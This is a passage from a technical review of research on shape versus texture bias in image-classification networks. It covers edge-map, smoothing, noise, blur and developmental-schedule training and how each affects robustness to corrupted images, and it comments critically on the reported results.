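An edge map can be made without a mask, and the simplest edge detectors are fixed filters such as the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. Along a row of pixels, it can double each pixel's value and subtract the values to its left and right. If the row is 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, the middle four pixels become 0, −80, 80 and 0, so only the jump from 10 to 90 remains. The filter also responds to single hairs in a cat's fur, so some texture survives. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues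 (2021) instead used a CNN trained to detect edges and turned its output into pure black and white.

Smoothing keeps more of the photograph. Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, used Perona-Malik diffusion, in which brightness spreads between neighbouring pixels much as heat does, except across edges:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial t} \;=\; \nabla\cdot\left(c\,\nabla I\right),\qquad c \;=\; e^{-\left(\lVert\nabla I\rVert/K\right)^2}$$

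Here I is the image, t is how long the smoothing has run, and ∇I is the local change in brightness. The constant K, set to 20, determines how large a change counts as an edge. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a difference of 5 between neighbouring pixels gives c = 0.94 and evens out quickly, while a difference of 60 gives c = 0.0001 and hardly changes. Like the bilateral filter in the suppression test, this smoothing removes faint variation in fur but keeps outlines and bold patterns such as stripes.

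### Circles made of corners

A network that learns to classify outlines may have learned the whole outline or only its pieces. Baker, Lu and colleagues, in *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), tested this with circles and squares, whose local and global shapes are easy to separate. They made 16,000 white outlines of many sizes and positions, kept a fifth for testing, and used the rest to retrain an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with two output classes. AlexNet misclassified 1.7% of the test outlines when only its last layer was retrained, and 1.0% when all its weights were. VGG-19, with only its last layer retrained, misclassified 2.3%.

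The researchers then showed the networks eight figures whose local and global shapes differed. Four were squares built from half-circles, and four were circles built from the corners of squares. AlexNet classified only two of the eight by their global shape, whichever way it had been retrained. It labelled all four squares "circle" and the two large circles "square". VGG-19 gave the same answers. A general preference for "circle", which was the answer for six of the eight figures, may explain some of the errors, but not why the networks labelled the large circles "square".

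In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues built circles and squares from straight lines, squiggles, clouds and stars, and labelled each figure by its overall shape, so the local pieces did not predict the label. AlexNet learned the task almost perfectly and now classified six of the eight conflicting figures by global shape. VGG-19 improved from two to four, which is no better than always answering "circle".

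Further tests suggested that AlexNet's improvement did not come from using global shape. When the researchers broke four of the figures into disconnected fragments, destroying the circle or square, the network gave the same answers with no reliable change in confidence. The network classified a circle built from fewer and larger corners as a square, with 84.6% confidence. It also failed on figures made of short lines pointing in random directions, labelling 1,350 of 1,369 circles correctly but only 59 of 1,369 squares. The paper gives the accuracy as 59.3%, but these counts give 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

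Baker and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to rely on coarser filters, which blur a row of small corners into a curve but do not relate one side of the figure to another. The fragments are good evidence for this, although there were only four. Retraining only the last layer gave nearly identical results, so the coarse filters must have come from the original training on photographs.

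Baker and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-50 from Geirhos and colleagues, who had trained it on repainted and ordinary photographs and then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. It labelled almost everything "circle" except squares, rectangles and a right triangle. Baker and colleagues present this as a failure of a network trained to have a shape bias. But Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of only 23% after the same training and fine-tuning, about the same as for an ordinary network. The test is therefore weak evidence about networks with a strong shape bias.

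*MindSet* (2024), a set of tools for running psychological experiments on networks, states that attempts to train networks to use global shape have failed. This fairly describes the CNNs in the silhouette and outline experiments, but it is too broad a claim about all networks, since transformers trained with captions did well on visual anagrams.

### More answers by shape, but no more robustness

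Training on edge maps can test whether repainted photographs make networks robust by teaching them to use shape or by showing them a variety of styles. Edge maps also remove texture, but they all share one plain style. If reliance on shape causes the robustness, edge maps should help about as much as repainted photographs.

Mummadi and colleagues compared the two on 20 ImageNet classes, with about 26,000 training photographs. They trained ResNet-18s in two stages, first on altered images and then on both altered images and ordinary photographs. For comparison, they trained one network on ordinary photographs only. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in general accuracy can't explain the results.

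The researchers repainted edge maps in the style of paintings. They also blended these repainted maps half and half with the original photographs. They trained one network first on edge maps and then on repainted and ordinary photographs.

To measure how much each network used shape, they took the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 classes, and counted how many it classified by shape and how many by texture. The table adds the usual shape bias, calculated from these counts. The last column is the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, so higher is better.

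| Altered training images | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Shape bias | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

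The network trained on edge maps classified images by shape four times as often as the ordinary network, but was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. The most robust network, trained on the blended images, classified by shape less often than any other except the ordinary one. If relying on shape caused the robustness, training on edge maps should have improved it a great deal, and training on blended images much less.

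Mummadi and colleagues credit the variety of styles instead. Repainting the edge maps raised accuracy under corruption from 62.0% to 71.8%, and blending the repainted edge maps with photographs raised it further. They think the best training images vary greatly in appearance but still resemble natural photographs. In support of this, they found that robustness fell when either the photograph or the repainted edge map dominated the blend. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using the styles of paintings, as Lin and colleagues had also found.

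Too little exposure to edges probably does not explain why the network failed to become robust. In the second stage of training, edge maps counted for only a hundredth as much as photographs in the loss, because a larger weight lowered accuracy on photographs. But repainted edge maps had the same small weight, and they helped considerably.

Mummadi and colleagues say that edge maps produce more shape bias than repainted photographs. This is true when shape bias is measured by the number of answers by shape, but the usual ratio reverses the order, because the network trained on repainted photographs almost never answered by texture. Across the six networks in the table, the correlation with accuracy under corruption is −0.04 for the number of answers by shape and 0.41 for the ratio, but six networks are too few to show that either correlation differs from zero. Both measures give the same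 order for edge maps and ordinary photographs, which is the most important comparison.

Mummadi and colleagues found the same result with a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121, the small network MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with a different normalisation method. Edge maps raised the number of shape-based answers by at least three quarters in all four networks, but did not improve accuracy under corruption in any of them. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 52.2%. In a larger test with 200 classes, training on edge maps and then on repainted photographs produced more shape-based answers than training on repainted photographs alone (337 against 273 of 880), but lower accuracy under corruption (47.7% against 52.4%).

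*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the opposite for corruption. It finds that edges make CNNs more robust, and calls shape "the key to build robust models". Its method adds the edge map to the network's input, so the network also receives a version of the image that small changes hardly alter. Mummadi and colleagues used edge maps only as training images. A network may well benefit from an edge detector that works on the damaged image, even if the network has not learned to rely on shape by itself.

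These results show that relying more on shape does not always make a classifier more robust to corruption. Shape may still help under other kinds of distribution shift, such as from photographs to sketches. For such shifts, Li and colleagues found that training on repainted images helped much more when the images were labelled by shape than by texture.

### Drawings in the middle and last layers

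Ordinary networks may already have many of the features that this training is meant to teach. Mummadi and colleagues tested this by retraining only the normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each feature map, and leaving the filters as they were after training on photographs. After retraining on blurred images, accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. After retraining on repainted images, the network classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, up from 63. The blur result shows that the filters were already extracting useful information, which the network had given too little weight. It is not a practical defence against blur, because the network was retrained on the same corruption used in the test.

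CNNs trained on photographs are poor at naming drawings, but other work has found that they represent drawings and photographs similarly. *The representation of object drawings and sketches* describes this conflict, and Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) tried to resolve it in *From photos to sketches*. They gave a CNN photographs, drawings and sketches of the same objects and compared the patterns of activity in each layer using representational similarity analysis. This method tests whether objects that the network represents similarly as photographs are also represented similarly as drawings. For example, if the network represents a photographed cat as closer to a dog than to a hammer, the same should be true for drawings.

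Singer and colleagues found that a network's representations of photographs, drawings and sketches had a very similar structure in the early and middle layers. The structure diverged in the last layers, and the network classified the drawings and sketches poorly. Fine-tuning the late layers on drawings restored much of the lost accuracy. The earlier layers had evidently extracted enough information from the lines to identify the objects, but the late layers were too specialised in photographs to use it. This fits with a result from Baker and colleagues, who taught a network to tell outlines apart by retraining only its last layer.

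People may not need extra processing to recognise drawings. According to *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, information about an object's category emerges in the brain about as fast for abstract drawings as for colour photographs.

A network can respond similarly to a photograph and a drawing without representing the whole shape, because the two often share many short stretches of contour. Drawings that share fewer of them make a stricter test. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* uses photographs of 24 items, realistic drawings of their contours, and cartoons made only of segments, triangles, squares and ellipses. A network needs to represent something more abstract than a giraffe's exact outline to match a photograph of the animal with such a cartoon.

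### Mixing edges into ordinary training

Training on edge maps alone would waste the colour and texture in photographs, so most practical methods combine the two. Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, blend the edge map of one photograph with a second photograph that they have cut into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled:

$$i \;=\; \lambda\,t + (1-\lambda)\,s$$

Here s is the edge map, t is the shuffled photograph, and λ is a random number that averages 0.8. The label is the class of the edge map, so a mixture of a cat's edges and a truck's shuffled pieces is labelled "cat", even though the truck makes up about 80% of it. The network has to find the cat's faint lines among the truck's textures and broken edges. Half the images in each training batch are ordinary photographs.

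The table compares this method with ordinary training and with the shape-texture debiased training of Li and colleagues. Lower is better for mCE.

| Network and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | mCE | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.4% | 36.2% | 2.0% | 75.0 | 20% |
| ResNet-50, debiased | 76.9% | 40.8% | 3.3% | 67.5 | 23% |
| ResNet-50, edge mixing | 77.1% | 41.7% | 5.4% | 58.5 | 24% |
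| ResNet-152, ordinary | 78.6% | 41.3% | 5.9% | 67.2 | 22% |
| ResNet-152, debiased | 79.7% | 45.5% | 12.5% | 58.9 | 29% |
| ResNet-152, edge mixing | 79.0% | 45.7% | 15.4% | 53.0 | 28% |
| ViT-B, ordinary | 79.5% | 40.7% | 34.6% | 50.8 | 33% |
| ViT-B, edge mixing | 85.5% | 56.4% | 62.9% | 35.9 | 38% |

Edge mixing reduced the corruption error more than debiased training did, without lowering accuracy on clean photographs. It takes less computation than repainting, because the edge maps and shuffled photographs can be prepared once and reused. Some of the six-point gain in accuracy for ViT-B may come from extra training, because Tripathi and colleagues started with a transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 20,000 more steps.

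Tripathi and colleagues attribute the robustness to shape. Shape bias rose by only four to six percentage points, but they think that score favours networks trained on repainted images. They prefer to measure the share of a network's internal features that encode shape, which they estimate from pairs of images with the same shape and different textures. That share rose from 0.170 to 0.195 in ResNet-50, and it correlated with robustness across their networks. The correlation is weak evidence that encoding shape makes networks robust, because the networks also differ in size, design and training.

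ResNet-50 also learned something rather specific about shape. Its accuracy rose from 14% to 36% on edge maps but stayed at 54% on silhouettes. A network that had learned to use outlines in general should have improved on both.

The distracting photograph may matter more than the edges. Mummadi and colleagues blended each photograph with its own plain edge map, which adds lines without adding variety. This raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.3 percentage points in DenseNet-121 and 3.8 in MobileNetV2, compared with 16.3 and 13.5 points for blends with repainted edge maps. Training a network on Tripathi and colleagues' blends without the edge maps, and with the photographs labelled some other way, would help to separate the effect of the photographs from that of the edges.

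Mishra and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on smoothed and ordinary photographs together, then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 76.7%, and the object-detection score on Pascal VOC rose from 70.7 to 74.4. Without the final fine-tuning, the network reached only 68.4% on ImageNet. Stronger smoothing reduced the gains. Gaussian blur, which also softens edges, raised the detection score to 73.3, so most of that gain did not depend on keeping the edges sharp.

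The largest reported gain was on ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy rose from 13.0% to 24.5%. But Li et al. and Tripathi et al. both measured about 24% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same dataset. The smoothed network may therefore be no better at sketches than an ordinary one, and most of the improvement may come from an unusually low baseline. Gains on photographs of aircraft, birds, dogs and cars were about one percentage point.

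Smoothing had a clearer advantage when networks learned without labels. In one such task, called Jigsaw, a network works out the original order of nine shuffled tiles, and researchers then reuse its learned features to classify objects. A ResNet-18 trained this way on ordinary photographs scored 74.8 on Pascal VOC. Adding smoothed photographs raised the score to 76.8, while training on Stylized-ImageNet lowered it to 13.8. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the painted patterns let the network solve the puzzle without learning about objects. When a network trains with class labels, the same patterns don't help it predict the label, so it learns to ignore them.

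In *Improving Robustness to Texture Bias via Shape-Focused Augmentation*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) alter the inside and outside of an object differently, for example by shifting the colours of a dog one way and those of the lawn behind it another. The surfaces vary between copies of an image but the object's outline stays in place, which makes it a more dependable clue. They report less texture bias and higher accuracy on the original images, whereas earlier methods that altered texture had often lowered that accuracy. The method needs a mask for every image.

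All these methods leave the outline unchanged. *Shift from Texture bias to Shape bias* (2023) argues that this is why they fail to produce networks that really rely on shape, and deforms the objects' edges to make their shapes more varied. This is a sensible addition, since a network trained on only a few versions of an outline can classify the object by memorising pieces of it.

### Changing the network for data dominated by shape

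Training on altered images takes a lot of computing. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) try to make a trained network use shape more by changing its max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map. They spread the window out to skip every other position, so a 3 by 3 window spans five positions instead of three. They leave the filters unchanged and train only the last layer on the new images.

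Sawada and colleagues also propose a way to decide when their altered network is worth using. They smooth each image while keeping its strong edges, then measure how similar the result is to the original on a scale where 1 means identical. Line drawings barely change and score close to 1, while photographs of fur lose much of their detail and score lower. They recommend the altered network for image collections that score above 0.8.

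| Images | Similarity after smoothing | Accuracy, ordinary ResNeXt-50 | Accuracy, wider max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Road signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% |

The recommended threshold doesn't work well even on these six collections. Four score above 0.8, but wider pooling helped on only two of them, by 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The loss on dog breeds was much larger than any gain. The score better predicted the results of a different network, trained on ImageNet with its filters spread out in the same way. That network improved on all four collections above the threshold, by 1.1 to 4.3 points, but fell to 45.0% on dog breeds.

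Sawada and colleagues attribute the effect of wider pooling to each unit seeing a larger area of the image. This is doubtful, because a standard ResNeXt-50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the start. Spreading out its window widens the receptive field by only about four pixels, and the top units already cover the whole image. The change more likely discards fine detail early and gives later filters input they were not trained for, which would explain why dog breeds suffered most. A network can become less sensitive to fine detail without using shape more, and accuracy on these collections can't distinguish the two.

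## Training on noisy and blurred images

Adding noise or blur to training photographs requires no masks, paintings or edge detectors. Both hide fine detail, including much of the texture, so they might push a network towards using shape and prepare it for damaged images. The first large experiment suggested that training on one kind of damage helped very little with other kinds. Later work found wider benefits, but the trained networks did poorly on images with fog or low contrast.

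### One distortion at a time

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested how well people and networks could sort images into 16 everyday categories under twelve kinds of distortion. The human data came from 82,880 trials, with three to six people in each experiment. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs matched people when only the colours changed, but did worse on every other distortion, and much worse on noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified nearly every picture as a bottle.

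The researchers then trained ResNet-50s from scratch on distorted images, at first with one distortion per network. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, it sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes worse.

Uniform noise adds a random amount between −*w* and *w* to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The results look much alike to people, although the researchers checked this only informally. Yet a network trained on either kind scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other. Two more networks, each trained on all the distortions except one kind of noise, did well on the distortions they were trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

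These conditions were harsh because the researchers reduced each picture's contrast to 30% before adding noise, so a given amount of noise obscured the picture as much as three times that amount would at full contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues ran a similar test in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), using the milder corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. Networks trained on all the other corruptions scored 90% on impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 54% after ordinary training. As in the 2018 experiment, the training set still contained other kinds of noise. When fog was left out instead, the networks scored 91% on it, only slightly better than the 90% after ordinary training.

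### Noise on half the images

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, partly reversed the 2018 result. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. Gaussian noise changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The results depended heavily on σ. The best value was about 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. A single well-chosen σ worked better on the other corruptions than a mixture of strengths, and fine-tuning worked better than training from scratch.

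They also trained on noise that a second small network, the generator, learned to make as harmful as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\varepsilon$$

Here θ is the classifier's weights, φ is the generator's weights, and δ is noise of fixed length ε. In adversarial training, the noise is tailored to each image. The generator never receives the image and treats every pixel independently, so it can learn only which distribution of random values is hardest for the classifier. For an ordinary ResNet-50, learned noise of length 16 was typically enough to cause an error, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. After training against the generator, these lengths rose to 95 for learned noise and 137 for Gaussian noise.

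The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-C. AugMix, a method by Hendrycks and co-authors, blends several randomly altered versions of a photograph into one.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | The 12 without noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 46% | 39% |
| Repainted and ordinary photographs | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 47% | 43% |
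| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 44% | 39% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 44% | 43% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 47% | 51% |

The fourth column is the fairest comparison because it excludes the noise corruptions that resemble the training images. Training on Gaussian noise still raised accuracy there by almost five percentage points, slightly more than training on repainted photographs did. Most of the gain came from corruptions that damage fine detail. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelated images and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. In Rusak and colleagues' detailed results, the noise-trained network did better than the one trained on repainted photographs on six of the twelve non-noise corruptions and worse on five, including snow, fog and low contrast, although they write that it did better on almost all of them.

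Noise and repainting seem to fix different weaknesses. A network trained on both reached 57% accuracy on fog and 53% on low contrast, well above networks trained on only one. In another variant, the generator could link neighbouring pixels, producing small blotches instead of separate dots. This raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, presumably because the blotches look more like snowflakes.

### Why noise training can hurt in fog

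Yin and colleagues explain the uneven gains in terms of spatial frequency. Most of the energy in a photograph is in low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies. The noise therefore obscures the faint high-frequency detail and leaves the broad forms fairly intact. A network trained on such images learns to ignore fine detail and rely on low frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies, so they harm this network's performance more than that of a network trained on clean images.

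To measure this, the researchers added one wave pattern at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} \;=\; X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

U is the wave pattern for one frequency and direction, v sets its strength, and r is randomly 1 or −1. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. On images with random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

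Their ImageNet results, all for ResNet-50, show how large the trade-off can be. For the "fine detail removed" column, the researchers filtered the high frequencies out of every training and test image. AutoAugment applies a mixture of simple changes that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images. The researchers left out its brightness and contrast changes because the test also includes them.

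| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Fine detail removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 58.8% |

Filtering out fine detail produced the same pattern as noise training, with gains on glass blur and losses on fog and contrast. This is good evidence for the frequency explanation, since the filter adds no noise.

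Training on noisy images lowered accuracy on foggy images by about ten percentage points in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, but by only two in those of Rusak and colleagues. Yin and colleagues added noise of varying strength to every training image, whereas Rusak and colleagues left half of theirs clean. That probably explains some of the difference, so the loss may be partly avoidable.

The frequency explanation also fails for fog. If networks learn to withstand whatever frequencies are disturbed in their training images, training on noise with the frequencies of fog should protect against fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on such noise, its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though it had become less sensitive to single low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of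 the information in a photograph. Another likely reason is that fog has structure that random waves of the same strength lack.

Training on a variety of image changes is a more practical remedy. AutoAugment improved robustness to fog, contrast changes and noise together, and on CIFAR-10-C it raised accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) likewise favours mixtures of changes at low, middle and high frequencies, and identifies AugMix as especially effective.

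### Cropping, colour, noise and blur

Hermann and colleagues used the cue-conflict images to test whether noise makes a network use shape, which the results above do not show. They began with random cropping, which nearly everyone applies to training images without thinking of it as a distortion. In standard ImageNet training, each image is a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph, enlarged to full size. A small crop of a cat may contain only fur and no outline, but it is still labeled "cat", so texture becomes a more reliable cue than shape.

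Replacing random crops with central ones raised shape bias in all four networks tested, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. It also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%, because random crops provide useful variety. Part of the texture bias in ordinary networks is therefore a side effect of random cropping, which people use to raise accuracy.

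The researchers next altered half of the training images in other ways while keeping the random crops. Gaussian noise alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, while random colour distortion raised it to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Cutting out a square made little difference, and rotating images made none. With central crops instead of random ones, noise raised shape bias to 42.2%.

Combining the changes had a larger effect. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it and gives the answers as shares of all the cue-conflict images.

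| Training | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
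| + more of the images altered | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times the training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

(The three cue-conflict figures in the "+ blur" row are identical to those the paper prints for noise alone, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.)

The last network answered by shape more often than by texture, though it had not trained on any repainted images. It classified 38% of images by neither cue, close to the ordinary network's 40%, so its higher score came from switching answers from texture to shape, not just from getting worse at textures.

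But accuracy on sketches did not keep rising with shape bias. Colour distortion raised shape bias by only six percentage points, yet it accounted for most of the improvement on sketches. The changes in the last two rows added more than 13 points of shape bias but did not improve accuracy on sketches, and accuracy on photographs kept falling. Training on many colours may simply have made the network less sensitive to the lack of colour in sketches. Even so, Hermann and colleagues present their results as evidence that networks with more shape bias do better on unusual images.

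### Where the texture bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether texture is easier for CNNs to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, labeled by either shape or texture. The cleanest test used Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a different large letter. An "H" made of small "S"s has the shape H and the texture S, and the two cues differ only in size. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned them faster and from fewer examples.

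The task of naming 1,000 classes may also contribute to texture bias, because telling similar breeds of dog apart may depend on their coats. The researchers compared networks whose main training used no class labels. After that training, they kept the filters fixed and trained only the final layers to name ImageNet classes.

AlexNet had a shape bias of 47.0% when trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, compared with 29.8% when trained with labels. For ResNet-50 the figures were 32.3% and 21.9%. Among methods that train a network to match altered copies of the same photograph, Exemplar lowered ResNet-50's shape bias to 14.4%, while SimCLR raised it to 37.0%. But SimCLR also distorts colours and blurs images, and a network trained with labels on images altered in the same way scored 40.4%. The alterations therefore explain SimCLR's higher score better than the matching task does.

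Architecture had smaller and less predictable effects:

- Replacing every sliding filter in a ResNet-50 with attention over a small neighbourhood left shape bias at 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of the comparison network.
- Three networks with designs modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The one that best matched brain and behavioural data scored 20.3%, no better than an ordinary CNN.
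- Among 16 strong ImageNet networks trained in the same way, the more accurate ones had more shape bias. This is the opposite of the trade-off that altered training images produce.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter most, which is reasonable if "data" includes changes made to the photographs before training. Their conclusion leaves open which property of ImageNet makes networks favour texture, since every network trained without the altered images did so, whatever its task or design.

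A network can also contain information about shape that its answers don't reflect. The researchers trained linear readouts to classify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the internal activity of AlexNet and ResNet-50, after both networks had ordinary ImageNet training with central crops. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Readouts from AlexNet's last layer of filters identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, while those from ResNet-50's identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. Accuracy for shape fell in the layers that turn these features into a decision.

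Texture-biased networks therefore extract a good deal of shape information but lose some of it before the output. This result fits the finding that other networks could classify outlines and shaded objects after only their last layer was retrained. The readout doesn't show what kind of shape information the networks extract, because pieces of contour might be enough to tell 16 categories apart.

### Starting with blurred images

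Infants see poorly at first, and some researchers suspect that this helps them learn to use overall form. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (Jang and Tong, 2024) proposes that CNNs rely too much on fine detail because they train on so few blurry images. If so, adding blur to the training images should make the networks' vision more like that of people.

*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023) compared several ways of training AlexNet on about 40,000 photographs in 16 categories. One network was trained on sharp images, one on blurred images, and one on an equal mixture throughout. A fourth was trained in a way that imitated how infants' vision sharpens. Its images were strongly blurred at first, and the blur decreased every ten epochs (passes through the training images)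 until it was gone for the last 20 of the 60 epochs.

Only the mixture produced human-like tolerance of blur. The network trained on blurred images alone did well only near the blur level it had trained on, and the infant-like schedule was hardly better than training on sharp images. The network on that schedule seems to have lost most of its tolerance once the blurred images stopped. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that Avberšek and co-authors had also found that the benefits of a blurred start lasted only if blurred images stayed in the training set.

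The mixture reduced texture bias only slightly. It also did not help networks recognise images with alternate tiles greyed out, a change that removes local detail but keeps the overall arrangement. People recognise such images well. Yoshihara and colleagues conclude that training on blurred images can help a network recognise blurred objects but does not by itself teach it to use global shape.

### Imitating the whole of visual development

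Lu and colleagues obtained a much higher shape bias by imitating three changes in human eyesight instead of one. They derived curves for sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from published measurements of people from birth to age 25. In the balanced version, each epoch stands for two months, so the simulated 25 years take 150 epochs.

They blur the image to match a given visual acuity. On a 224-pixel image, the formula gives a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision (seeing at 20 feet what a normal adult sees at 600) and a hardly noticeable 0.3 pixels for normal adult vision. They also mix the photograph with a greyscale copy and gradually increase the share of colour.

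For contrast, they split the image into wave patterns and delete those with a power below a threshold:

$$T_t \;=\; \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how high the threshold is at birth and how fast it falls. In the balanced version β is 0.0001, so at birth, when C is near 0, the threshold removes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. By adulthood C is close to 1, so almost every pattern remains.

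Different training settings favour shape or accuracy. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, the version that favours accuracy reached a shape bias of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training, and was also slightly more accurate (65.0% against 63.0%). The version that favours shape reached a shape bias of 0.90. Shape bias can therefore increase without reducing accuracy, at least up to a point. The balanced version also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including two vision transformers.

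Contrast was the most important of the three ingredients. In one test, it gave a shape bias of 0.73 by itself, compared with 0.85 for the full balanced schedule. Blur alone gave 0.41, and blur with colour gave 0.44. The small effect of blur agrees with the findings of Hermann and colleagues and Yoshihara and colleagues. Contrast may matter more because deleting weak patterns removes the faint detail of fur or grass but keeps strong edges, whereas blur softens the edges too. Contrast sensitivity also matures later than acuity, so images with altered contrast stay in training longer than blurred ones.

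The order of the images also had some effect. When the researchers used the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order, shape bias was lower for most of training. This suggests that the schedule increases shape bias more than ordinary augmentation with the same images would.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned overall form using IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as the buildings of a village, form a shape such as a cat. The shape-favouring network named the hidden shape in 36% of the pictures, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on repainted photographs. The figures were 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Lu and colleagues state that they told such models to look for the shape, but the prompt they print only asks for one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so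 naming the scene would have been a sensible answer. The comparison among the ResNets is fairer, though hidden shapes usually stand out more when fine detail is missing, which favours a network trained without much of it.

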